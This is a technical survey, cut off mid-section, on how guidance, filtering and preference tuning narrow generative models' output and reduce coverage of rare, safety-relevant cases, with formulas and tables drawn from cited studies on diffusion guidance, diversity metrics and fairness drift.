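# How Strong Steering of Generative Models Affects Their Coverage of Rare, Safety-Relevant Cases

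## Coverage, rare cases and how both are measured

A generative model is a computer program that learns from examples, such as photographs, text or brain scans, and then produces new ones of the same kind. Image generators and chatbots are familiar types. Developers usually steer these models, which means they make them produce more of a wanted attribute, such as sharpness in pictures or helpfulness in answers. Guidance pushes each sample toward the attribute during generation. Filtering discards low-scoring material, either before training or after generation. Preference tuning trains the model further on human or automated judgments of which outputs are better.

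Each method makes some outputs more likely and others less likely, and the less likely ones may include rare cases that matter for safety, such as a pedestrian lying in the road, an unusual tumour, or a user who hints at self-harm in slang. The concern is that strong steering narrows a generative model's output, that this output is used to train or test another system, and that the second system then fails when one of the missing situations arises. These steps don't necessarily follow from one another, because a generator may narrow in harmless ways, a developer may mix its output with plenty of real data, and a classifier may cope well with cases that were absent from its training. Reusing model output is at least common practice. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes how one branch of Olmo 3, a family of openly released language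 models, was trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models.

### Distributions, tails and two words that come apart

This section treats a model as a probability distribution, a rule that gives every possible output a probability. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) defines a language model this way, as a distribution over sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) from which the program draws one token after another. The tail is the low-probability part of the distribution, where rare cases lie. Problems in the tail are easy to overlook. For example, when models degrade over several generations of training on the output of earlier models, which is called model collapse, rare patterns fade first while average performance still looks stable.

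Coverage is the extent to which cases that occur, or could occur, in the world appear in a model's output or a data set. Diversity is how much the samples in a set differ from one another. A million street scenes can vary in city, weather, season and traffic and still include no wheelchair user crossing against the light, while a folder containing only wheelchair users at crossings has little diversity but covers that case well. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) makes the same distinction between metrics. Some compare a sample with a reference set, and so measure coverage of that set. Others, including the Vendi Score itself, use only the differences within the sample.

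### How a case disappears without reaching zero

A case can disappear from a finite sample long before the model becomes unable to produce it. If a case has probability p, it appears np times on average in n independent samples, and the chance that it never appears is (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, a case with probability 1 in 1,000 appears 10 times on average in 10,000 samples, and the chance of missing it is about 1 in 22,000. If steering makes the case 100 times rarer, the expected count drops to 0.1 and the chance of never seeing it rises to about 90%. A 95% chance of at least one example would then require roughly 300,000 samples instead of 3,000.

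Whether steering can plausibly make something 100 times rarer depends on how hard it pushes and on how the rare case scores. An idealised formula makes both visible. Let p(x) be the original probability of an output x, and let s(x) be a score for how much of the wanted attribute x has. Steering of strength k then gives the tilted distribution

$$p_k(x) \propto p(x)\, s(x)^k$$

where the sign ∝ stands for equality after rescaling, so that the probabilities again add up to one. At k = 0 nothing changes. As k grows, high-scoring outputs crowd out the rest.

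In theory, guidance, filtering and preference tuning are all versions of this. In guidance, the score is the probability that x shows the wanted attribute. For a model that already follows a prompt, k equals γ − 1, where γ is the guidance scale that users of image generators set. Real guidance departs from this ideal because it acts on unfinished, noisy images. A filter that keeps each sample with probability s(x) gives k = 1, and several such filters in a row give a higher k. A hard cut-off gives all samples below the threshold a score of zero, which removes them entirely at any strength.

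In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) used preference tuning to train a summarising model to maximise a reward r(x) minus a penalty for drifting from its starting distribution p(x). The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The distribution that exactly maximises this objective is proportional to p(x)·exp(r(x)/β), which is the tilted distribution again, with s = exp(r) and k = 1/β. They set β to 0.05, so k is 20.

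Suppose a rare group makes up 5% of a model's output, the score is 0.6 on this group and 0.9 on everything else, and the developer then increases k.

| Strength k | Share of the rare group | Expected count in 10,000 samples | Share if the two scores are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 500 | 5% |
| 1 | 3.4% | 339 | 7.3% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 69 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 9 | 75% |

Although 0.6 is not a very low score, the rare group's share of outputs shrinks about 55-fold at k = 10, and at k = 20 it would be about 1 output in 63,000. Only the ratio of the two scores matters, so halving both would change nothing. The last column uses the same method and strengths, but there the scorer gives the rare group the higher score, so strong steering makes that group common. The direction of steering therefore matters as much as its strength, and it has to be measured for each scorer because the formula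 doesn't determine it.

### Precision and recall

Image researchers long evaluated generators with a single number, usually the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares real and generated images by the features that an image classifier extracts from them. A lower FID is better. In *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) trained two generators of handwritten digits with similar FIDs, 32 and 29. One produced realistic images of only some of the ten digits, while the other produced poor images that seemed to cover all ten. Because FID did not distinguish these two failures, they split the comparison into precision and recall. Precision is, roughly, the share of generated samples that look real, and recall is the share of real data that the generated samples cover.

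Most later work uses the definitions of precision and recall from *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019). The method turns every image into a point in a feature space and draws a sphere around each real point, just large enough to touch its third-nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated points that land inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the share of real points that land inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the generated points. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues restricted a face generator more and more tightly to its most typical outputs, an early form of steering for quality, recall fell to zero while precision stayed high. They also found that some image classes, including lemons and broccoli, had a good FID but very low recall. These classes vary little, so a generator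 can miss much of their variation without worsening its FID much.

Recall largely misses the damage tilting does, because it measures whether the generator reaches a region at all and barely reflects how often. In *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021) took a balanced set of generated digits and replaced more and more of the digits 1 to 9 with zeros. Standard recall did not change until the other nine digits had disappeared entirely. Frequencies can matter a good deal when a model is trained on the data. In a second experiment, Alaa and colleagues had four generators imitate the records of Brazilian COVID-19 patients, then trained a model on each synthetic set to predict deaths among real patients. The set with the best standard precision gave an AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The set that scored best on their own precision measure,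 which takes frequencies into account, gave 0.79. The gap is wide, though four generators are a small sample.

Recall can even rise when a generated set loses most of its samples. In *M3-Score*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026) randomly deleted 80% of a set of generated brain scans, and recall rose from 0.086 to 0.308. With fewer generated points, each point's neighbours are farther away, so the spheres are larger and contain more real scans. An alternative metric, also called coverage, puts the spheres around the real points and counts how many contain a generated point. It fell after the deletion, as it should. By this metric, the generated scans covered 38% of the real ones, while scans of other real patients covered 97%, even though the generated scans were hard to tell from real ones by eye. This generator had not been steered, so a good part of the gap between a model's output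 and the real world can exist before steering begins.

The coverage metric also has faults. Park and Kim (2023), in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models*, point out that tightly bunched generated samples can score highly by falling inside many large spheres around real samples at once. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran simple checks on six pairs of such metrics, and every metric failed many of them. They conclude that none can establish whether a generator is good in absolute terms. The metrics are more reliable for comparing two settings of the same generator with equal sample sizes, which is the kind of comparison that studies of steering mostly make.

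### Diversity of text, and the Vendi score

Language models often have no reference set against which to measure recall, so researchers measure diversity instead. Kirk and colleagues used three measures that are common in this literature. Distinct n-grams counts the different runs of one to five words in a set of outputs, with a correction for length. Embedding distance converts each output into a point that represents its meaning and averages the distance between all pairs of points. Logical diversity, or NLI diversity, uses a natural language inference model, which classifies whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. More contradictions and fewer entailments give a higher score. Kirk and colleagues applied each measure to 16 answers to the same prompt, averaged over 500 prompts, and also to a pool with one answer from each prompt. The two results can differ because a model may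 give similar answers to any one prompt but varied answers across prompts.

The measures also disagree with one another. On story-writing prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 to 0.80 between the untuned Olmo 3 and its reasoning branch, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, meaning that the stories became more alike even as their wording became more varied. Contradictions between outputs don't always indicate useful variety either. When the researchers stopped the reasoning models from writing out their reasoning on school mathematics problems, logical diversity rose because the models gave more wrong answers, which contradicted one another.

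The Vendi score of Friedman and Dieng boils a set down to an effective number of distinct items. It starts from a table K of similarities between all n samples, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. With λᵢ for the eigenvalues of K/n,

$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

A set of identical samples scores 1, and a set of n samples with nothing in common scores n. A set with ten equally common kinds of sample scores 10 if samples of the same kind are identical and samples of different kinds have nothing in common.

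Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures of this general type. They split diversity into variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly the samples spread over them) and disparity (how different the kinds are), and built series of data sets that each varied only one of these. No measure responded to one component alone. Average embedding distance, the most popular choice, ranked the data sets worse than several alternatives, including the Vendi score. A reader therefore cannot tell from a reported fall in "diversity" whether kinds of output have vanished, become rarer or become more alike, which is most of what one wants to know about rare cases.

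### Pass@k

Where a program can check answers, as in mathematics and coding, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over problems. (This k is unrelated to the strength of steering.) For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, or one minus the chance that all k attempts fail. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k at large k comes closer to measuring coverage because it includes solutions that the model finds only rarely. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve up to 256 attempts, because tuning can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256.

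*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that also applies to rare cases generally. Model A solves each problem in half of its attempts, while model B always solves one half of the problems and never solves the other half. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but with ten attempts A reaches 0.999 and B stays at 0.5. When k is large, however, a model can also succeed by luck. An untuned model given 8,192 attempts scored 100% on a set of probability questions that had only 30 different answers. Dragoi and colleagues propose counting only the problems that a model solves in at least a stated share of its attempts.

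### A healthy average and a missing case

Every measure described so far is an average over samples, pairs or problems, and an average weights a rare case roughly by its frequency. For example, real data might contain 50 equally common kinds of scene and one dangerous kind with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, each kind unlike all the others. If a steered generator reproduces the 50 perfectly but never produces the dangerous one, its precision is perfect and its recall is 0.999. Average embedding distance barely changes, because only 0.2% of all pairs include the dangerous kind. The Vendi score is 50.0, against 50.2 for the real data. If the generator also produced two harmless new kinds as often as the other 50, its score would be 52, higher than the real data's.

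*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduces a family of diversity scores with an adjustable order, and recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 because they give rare items more weight. At order 0.1 the real data in the example score 50.8, so the dangerous kind counts for 0.8 of an item instead of 0.2. A lower order helps only if the sample contains the dangerous kind, and sixteen answers to a prompt will miss a 1-in-1,000 response 98% of the time. Reference sets have the same problem. Nishankar and colleagues used 500 real images, and a set of that size has about a 60% chance of containing no example of a 1-in-1,000 condition. If it contains none, neither recall nor the coverage metric can show that the generated images have lost the condition.

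The more dependable method is to name the case in advance and count it. This requires a large sample and a reliable way of recognising the case, which may be expensive. If the case never appears in n samples, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that its frequency is below about 3/n. If a case with a natural frequency of 1 in 1,000 is absent from 10,000 steered samples, steering has very probably made it at least three times rarer, but those samples cannot show whether steering made it five times rarer, made it a hundred times rarer or eliminated it.

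## How guidance narrows what a diffusion model produces

Most widely used image generators are diffusion models, and guidance is the usual way to steer them. It is also the easiest kind of steering to study, because its strength is a number that the user sets for each image without changing the model. Researchers can run the model at several strengths from the same random starting points and attribute the differences in output to guidance alone.

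### From noise to image

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to real images, in amounts from a faint grain to pure static, and a network learns to predict that noise. To generate an image, a program starts from pure static, uses the network to predict the noise in it, removes a little of that noise, and repeats, usually for ten to a few hundred steps. The overall layout forms in the early steps and the fine detail in the late ones.

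The predicted noise also serves as a direction. Let z be a noisy image, σ its noise level and c the prompt or class label. For a well-trained network, the prediction ε(z, c) satisfies

$$\varepsilon(z,c) \approx -\sigma\,\nabla_z \log p(z\mid c)$$

where p(z | c) is the probability density of noisy images that fit c. The gradient ∇ points toward more probable noisy images, so removing the predicted noise moves the picture that way.

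### Classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance

Prafulla Dhariwal and Alexander Nichol introduced classifier guidance in 2021. It needs a second network, a classifier that estimates p(c | z), the probability that a noisy image z belongs to class c. At each step, the program finds the small change to the image that would most increase p(c | z) and adds w times that change to the ordinary denoising step. In the ideal case, this produces the tilted distribution with strength k = w.

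Classifier guidance has two drawbacks. Developers must train a classifier on noisy images, because an ordinary one won't work. The method also resembles an adversarial attack, since both change an image to make a classifier more confident, so guided images might score well on classifier-based metrics such as FID partly because they fool classifiers.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier. They trained a single network to work both with and without a label, by blanking out the label at random during training. Blanking it 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well, and 50% worked worse. At each sampling step the network then makes two predictions, ε(z, c) with the label and ε(z) without it, and the program extrapolates from the second through the first:

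$$\tilde\varepsilon = \varepsilon(z) + \gamma\,[\varepsilon(z,c) - \varepsilon(z)]$$

Ho and Salimans wrote this as (1 + w)·ε(z, c) − w·ε(z), so γ = 1 + w. At γ = 0 the label has no effect, at γ = 1 the result is the network's learned prediction for that label, and values above 1 move the prediction further in the direction from ε(z) to ε(z, c). By Bayes' rule, the difference ε(z, c) − ε(z) is proportional to the gradient of log p(c | z), so the generator acts as its own classifier and the ideal result is again the tilted distribution. Nearly all large diffusion systems now use this method, according to Jin, Shi and Gu (2025) in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*.

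When Ho and Salimans introduced classifier-free guidance, they warned that the resulting loss of diversity could do harm in applications where some parts of the data are already underrepresented.

### Why guided samples do not follow the tilted distribution

Guidance tilts the distribution at each noise level separately. An exact sampler would tilt the distribution of clean images first and then derive the noisy distributions from it, which gives a different result at every noise level above zero. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves that the final samples also differ and describes how.

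Suppose a data set has two classes that never overlap, such as cats and fire engines. A perfect classifier gives every clean cat picture a probability of 1 of being a cat. Since 1 raised to any power is still 1, the tilted distribution is the ordinary distribution of cat pictures at any guidance strength. But under heavy noise, a cat and a fire engine look much the same, so the classifier is unsure and its gradient pushes the picture away from fire engines. In a one-dimensional version of this set-up, Chidambaram and colleagues proved that as guidance grows, almost all samples end up near the edge of their class farthest from the other class. By the same logic, a picture of a cat on a bright red sofa could become less likely under strong guidance, even though it clearly shows a cat.

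Chidambaram and colleagues also found a reason why very strong guidance distorts images. A sample's path first moves beyond the real data and then returns. The network had little training data in that outer region, and they constructed cases in which an arbitrarily small prediction error stops the sample from returning if guidance is strong enough.

Arwen Bradley and Preetum Nakkiran reached the same negative conclusion in 2024 with a simple Gaussian example. According to Chidambaram and colleagues, Bradley and Nakkiran also compared samplers that add fresh noise at each step with samplers that don't, and the two behaved differently under the same guidance. So even for a given model and prompt, the output distribution depends on the sampler as well as the guidance scale.

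Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, argue that most of the distortion from guidance disappears when data has many dimensions. They studied two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. In two dimensions, guided samples overshot the centre of the target class and spread less widely than its real members. In 200 dimensions, both effects were practically absent, even at a guidance strength of γ = 16. The relative overshoot shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

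Generation has two phases. In the first, the sample's class is not yet settled, and guidance pushes the sample toward the wanted class. Once the class is settled, and if the classes are far apart, the network's predictions with and without the label are nearly the same, so multiplying their difference by the guidance strength γ has almost no effect. The features of the individual image form in this second phase.

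Guidance may still reduce coverage in practice, even though an image consists of many thousands of numbers. The argument that it does almost no harm at that size treats each class as a single round cloud, but a prompt such as "a street at night" covers many kinds of picture, and the model may well choose among them while guidance is still active. Experiments in the same paper also suggest that real models remain some way from the ideal. When guidance was modified to fade out by itself, recall rose in all five image models tested, for example from 0.575 to 0.596 in one and from 0.522 to 0.537 in another, so ordinary guidance must have been reducing these models' coverage somewhat.

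### Prompts that cover several kinds of image

Jin and colleagues analysed a prompt that covers several kinds of image, some more common than others, and divided generation into three stages. In the first, noise hides the differences between the kinds, and guidance pulls every sample toward a magnified average of all of them, which lies closer to the common kinds because they count for more. In the second, each sample settles into one kind. Fewer samples reach a rare kind as guidance grows, because the early pull has already moved them out of the region that leads to it, though the region itself does not shrink. In the third, guidance makes samples of the same kind more alike.

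Their image tests fit this account, but mostly as illustration rather than measurement. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", strong early guidance gave mostly bathrooms with large windows and cool colours, while weak early guidance gave more varied layouts. To test the late stage, they took a half-finished picture of a futuristic city, added small random disturbances and completed it several times. With strong late guidance, the results differed by a mean squared error of 0.0025, compared with 0.0103 when guidance stayed weak.

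Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, derived an exact formula for the guided distribution in a similar setting. Here the images that fit the prompt form several Gaussian clouds of equal width, all at the same distance from a centre, and the images generated without a prompt form one cloud at that centre. The single cloud is deliberately crude, because real image models produce much poorer pictures without a prompt. The guided distribution is then a product of two factors:

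$$p_\gamma(x\mid c) = W_\gamma(x)\cdot \hat p_\gamma(x\mid c)$$

The factor p̂ is the original mixture with every component moved γ times as far from the centre and given γ times the variance. This exaggerates the features that distinguish each kind of image. The factor W is a weight that is largest at the "zero-noise sample", the image the sampler would produce if it started from all zeros instead of random noise.

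The weight arises because the sampler starts from noise with a variance of 1, while producing the full magnified mixture would require a variance of γ. Extreme starting points are therefore too rare, and so are the images they lead to. As a result, samples concentrate around the image that comes from the middle of the noise distribution.

A one-dimensional example from Pfrommer and colleagues shows the effect of W. It uses a mixture with two equal peaks at −3 and 3, each with a variance of 1, and an unprompted distribution with a single peak at 0. By symmetry, each peak keeps exactly half of the samples at any guidance strength, so neither disappears. But the outer side of each peak thins out. Without guidance, half of a peak's samples lie farther from zero than its centre. At γ = 10, only 3.3% lie beyond the magnified centre.

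The two peaks remain because they are equal. The general theorem also covers unequal peaks. In one dimension, a peak with an original share of π ends up with a share of about Φ(√γ·Φ⁻¹(π)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The table applies this formula to a peak that holds 5% of the original distribution and compares the result with exact tilting.

| γ | Two equal peaks: samples beyond a peak's centre | 5% peak: share under guidance | 5% peak: share under exact tilting |
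|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 34% | 1.0% | 0.28% |
| 4 | 18% | 0.05% | 0.0008% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 0.00001% | practically zero |

Guidance shrinks the rare peak less than exact tilting does here. At γ = 4, guidance puts 1 sample in 2,000 in the rare peak, while exact tilting puts about 1 in 130,000 there. Even so, the rare peak loses 99% of its share under guidance. The concentration reduces the rare peak's share because the zero-noise sample lies in the common peak.

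Pfrommer and colleagues also proved that the collapse has a limit. However large γ is, the weight W never becomes narrower, relative to the width of the original clouds, than a cloud with a variance of 1. This limits how tightly samples can bunch, but it doesn't guarantee a rare kind a minimum share, as the third column shows. The sizes in the table also depend on assumptions that real models don't meet. Pfrommer and colleagues call the equal widths unrealistic, and at γ = 4 the example puts the peaks at −12 and 12, where there are almost no original data.

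They then looked for the predicted effects in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a version of FLUX.2 (a newer text-to-image model) and two smaller models, generating 10,000 images for each prompt at each guidance strength. Guidance pushed groups of similar images outward along the directions that the theory predicts and had no net effect along random directions. They also tested prompts whose images split almost evenly between two versions, such as an animal facing left or right. As the guidance strength γ rose from 1 to 12, the version shown by the zero-noise sample became more common, but some images still showed the other version.

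These last results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its usual size, because the main comparison used the five prompts with the largest shifts. They also provide little evidence about rare cases, because Pfrommer and colleagues discarded every prompt for which the less common version made up under 15% of the unguided images.

### How much recall and quality change

The clearest measurements of lost coverage come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) applied classifier guidance to a model that already followed class labels, and raised the extra strength from 0 to 4 (γ from 1 to 5). They did this with an ordinary classifier and with a robust one, trained to withstand adversarial attacks.

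| γ | Precision, ordinary classifier | Recall, ordinary classifier | Precision, robust classifier | Recall, robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

Recall fell at every step, and the tradeoff between precision and recall worsened as guidance grew. With the ordinary classifier, raising γ from 1 to 1.5 increased precision by 0.07 and reduced recall by 0.06, while raising it from 3 to 5 increased precision by 0.02 and reduced recall by 0.09. The robust classifier gave a slightly better tradeoff, but recall still fell by 0.26.

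Recall barely changes when a region merely becomes rarer, so a fall from 0.65 to 0.37 is large. Part of the fall may come from how recall is measured. When generated images bunch together, the spheres around them shrink and contain fewer real images, even if the generator still reaches the same general area. This bunching is also a loss for a developer who wants a training set with the full variety of each class.

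Ho and Salimans tested classifier-free guidance over the same range on ImageNet, with 50,000 images at each strength. FID, which is lower when the generated images as a group are closer to real ones, improved from 7.27 without guidance to 2.43 at γ = 1.3, because the gain in quality outweighed the loss of variety. It then worsened to 21.5 at γ = 5, far worse than with no guidance. The Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier can label the images with confidence, rose throughout, from 82 to 421, so the images kept getting easier to recognise even as strong guidance moved them away from the real ones.

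Users of text-to-image models usually choose far higher values than 1.3. The default is 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2. When Jin and colleagues raised γ from 3 to 9 on a text-to-image model, FID worsened from 28.3 to 39.0, colour saturation doubled, and a score trained on human preferences fell from 0.89 to 0.22. Their diversity score, in which higher values mean more variety, hardly changed. It was 1.07 at γ = 3, 1.10 at 5, 1.11 at 7 and 1.08 at 9.

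Two features of the sweep weaken this as evidence against a steady loss of diversity. The sweep starts at γ = 3, where much of the narrowing may already have happened. It also used only 10 sampling steps, too few for strong guidance to work properly. At γ = 9, increasing the steps from 10 to 20 lowered FID from 39.0 to 29.1 and raised the diversity score from 1.08 to 1.20. Much of the apparent damage at high strength therefore came from coarse sampling, and distorted images can differ from one another without covering more of the real world.

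### Which groups lose share

None of these metrics shows who or what disappears from the images. The best evidence on that comes from fairness research, which counts how often named groups, such as women and men, appear. These groups are not especially rare, but the same method would work for rare cases.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, split the error in a group's share into two parts. Let Q_γ be the group's share of the images at guidance scale γ, T the target share, and γ₀ a reference scale, which for an ordinary model is 1. Then

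$$Q_\gamma - T = (Q_\gamma - Q_{\gamma_0}) + (Q_{\gamma_0} - T)$$

The first bracket is the guidance bias, which changes with the scale. The second is the model bias, which exists even before guidance increases. Kim and colleagues proved that exact tilting leaves group shares unchanged at every strength if the classifier's scores have the same distribution in each group. Otherwise, the group that tends to score lower loses share.

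For classifier-free guidance, the implicit score depends on the comparison between prompted and unprompted images. Suppose that two groups differ only in how common they are. Under exact tilting, the odds of the first group against the second are then

$$\text{odds}_\gamma = \text{odds}_1 \cdot \left(\frac{\text{odds}_1}{\text{odds}_0}\right)^{\gamma-1}$$

where odds₁ applies to images generated with the prompt and odds₀ to images generated without it. A group shrinks if it is less common with the prompt than without. For example, a group that makes up 5% of the prompted images and 10% of the unprompted ones falls to 0.6% at γ = 4. If it makes up only 2% of the unprompted images, it rises to 47%. Being rare does not by itself doom a group. What counts is whether the prompt makes it rarer than it would otherwise be. Real guidance departs from exact tilting, so these figures indicate a direction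 and no more.

Kim and colleagues first tested classifier guidance on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, by requesting either a smile or blond hair at guidance scales from 0 to 13. With an ordinary classifier, the share of women varied across the scales by 20.6 percentage points for smiling and 39.2 points for blond hair, and it shifted toward the majority gender. When they retrained the classifier so that its scores had similar distributions for women and men, the variation fell to 3.5 and 12.4 points. They used the same diffusion model throughout, so the classifier must have caused most of the drift.

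Some of that drift is correct, however. At a scale of 0, the model ignores the requested attribute. If blond people in the photographs are mostly women, a faithful model must produce more women once the request for blond hair takes effect. A model that holds the share of women constant may be fairer, but it covers the real distribution of blond people less accurately.

Kim and colleagues used text-to-image models to generate portraits of people in 33 occupations at five guidance scales, with three runs of 100 images for each occupation and scale. An automatic classifier labeled the gender in each portrait. On FLUX.2, the share of women in an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points as the guidance scale γ went from 1 to 5. At its most unbalanced scale, the average occupation was 44.3 points from an even split, so about 94% of the portraits showed the same gender. The corresponding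 distances for Stable Diffusion 3 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 were 43.0 and 32.5 points.

Guidance accounts for the smaller part of this imbalance. On FLUX.2, the variation across guidance scales averaged 15.9 points, so the average occupation must already have been at least 28 points from an even split at γ = 1. Kim and colleagues' modified guidance, which adjusts the unprompted prediction, reduced the variation to 8.4 points and the largest imbalance to 36.0. In a smaller test with four racial groups on Stable Diffusion 3, shares varied by 20.2 points under ordinary guidance and by 16.0 under modified guidance.

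Stronger guidance did not always favour the majority. Kim and colleagues compared low and high guidance scales for 25 occupations with known workforce statistics, using four prompt wordings for each. On FLUX.2, guidance strengthened the real-world majority in 96% of the cases where that majority was male, but in only 40% of those where it was female. It tended to remove women when the female share was below 63% and to add them when it was above. On Stable Diffusion 3, this threshold was 61%.

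The odds formula explains the pattern. The unprompted images leaned female, so an occupation with 55% women had a smaller share of women than the reference, and that share fell as guidance grew. With a reference of 63%, exact tilting would cut a share of 55% to 31% at γ = 4. Kim and colleagues tested this explanation by shifting the unprompted prediction toward men, and the turning point moved to 50% on FLUX.2 and 52% on Stable Diffusion 3. This is stronger evidence than the sweeps alone because changing the supposed cause also changed the effect.

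Most of the drift seems to occur at low guidance scales. Kim and colleagues use this to explain why their method helped less on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which they tested from a scale of 2.5 upward, than on the two newer models, which they tested from 1.5 and 1. A developer who finds little difference between γ = 5 and γ = 9 could therefore miss a shift that occurs below γ = 5.

A model balanced at one guidance scale (γ) does not necessarily stay balanced at others. Kim and colleagues took versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that two earlier methods had balanced at γ = 7.5 and ran them at scales from 2.5 to 12.5. The share of women still varied by 19.3 percentage points in one version and 13.2 in the other. Anyone who measures how often a rare case appears in a synthetic data set would need to measure it again after changing the guidance scale.

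## Classifiers trained on strongly guided images

Strong guidance makes generated images less varied, but the loss matters for safety only if a system trained on those images performs worse. Researchers can test this by generating labelled images of the same classes at several guidance scales, training a separate classifier on each set, and testing every classifier on the same real photographs. If the set size and training method are held constant, any consistent difference in accuracy must come from guidance. But diversity may not be the reason, because guidance also changes how realistic the images are and how well they match their labels.

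### Low guidance, but not the lowest

Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022), in *Fake it till you make it*, used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make synthetic copies of ImageNet-100, a set of about 127,000 photographs in 100 classes. They noticed that the default guidance scale of 7.5 gave detailed pictures that looked too much alike, so they also tried a scale of 2. With the class name as the prompt, the lower scale raised the trained classifier's accuracy on real photographs from 43.1% to 63.5%, compared with 87.4% for a classifier trained on the real photographs. Prompt wording also mattered less at the lower scale. Accuracy across four kinds of prompt ranged from 43.1% to 51.5% at a scale of 7.5, and from 63.1% to 64.8% at 2.

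Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023), in *Diversity and Diffusion*, found a similar gain on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, from 26.3% at a scale of 7.5 to 43.4% at 2.5. At a scale of 1, which means no guidance, most images were incoherent, and the classifier trained on them did much worse than the other two. However, Sariyildiz and colleagues reported that scales from 1 to 3 all worked well on their 100 classes, so the effect of removing guidance seems to depend on the set-up.

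The most detailed sweep comes from Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*. They generated 54 synthetic versions of ImageNet with 1.3 million images each, varying the generator, the prompts and the guidance scale, and trained a classifier on each version. They also scored the images for recognisability and diversity. Recognisability ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a classifier trained on real photographs assigns the images to their intended classes. Diversity measures how widely the images of one class spread in a feature space. The table gives their results for Stable Diffusion with its best prompts, which combined the class name with an automatic caption of a real ImageNet photograph.

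| Guidance scale | Accuracy on real photographs | Recognisability | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 54.7% | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 55.0% | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 54.1% | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 51.1% | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 47.0% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 7.5 | 40.4% | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 33.6% | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Guidance trades diversity for label accuracy. At low scales, many images don't clearly show the class they are labelled with, and a little guidance fixes some of these with an acceptable loss of variety. Above a scale of about 4, recognisability hardly improves, and the trained classifier's accuracy on real photographs falls steeply. The best scale for Imagen, another text-to-image model, was 1.5, which gave 61.5% accuracy, compared with 58.5% at a scale of 1 and 60.6% at 2. The best scale also depends on the prompts. Fan and colleagues found that varied prompts worked best at a scale of about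 2, while repetitive ones, such as the bare class name, worked best at 1.5, presumably because weaker guidance made up for the missing variety.

Generating more images did not make up for strong guidance. Fan and colleagues also tested their classifiers on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of real photographs that closely resembles the original test set. With class names as prompts, training on 64 million images generated at a scale of 7.5 gave an accuracy of 26.9%, while training on 250,000 images generated at a scale of 2 gave 28.7%.

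### Classes with few real examples

All of these results are averages over classes that were about equally common. Chen, Zhang and Romero-Soriano (2025), in *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough for Effective Training Image Generation*, tested guidance on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with rare classes. It omits most of the original photographs, leaving between 5 and 1,280 per class. Chen and colleagues added generated images until every class had 1,280 images. To keep the additions varied but realistic, they gave the generator the class name and a blend of two real photographs of that class, and randomly deleted part of the blended information. Each training batch was half real images and half generated ones.

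They compared four guidance scales on 90 classes, 30 from each frequency group.

| Guidance scale | All classes | Many real images (100 or more) | Medium (20 to 100) | Few (20 or fewer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.3% | 75.5% | 72.0% | 72.3% |
| 4 | 72.9% | 75.3% | 72.2% | 71.2% |
| 7 | 70.5% | 74.5% | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 63.5% |

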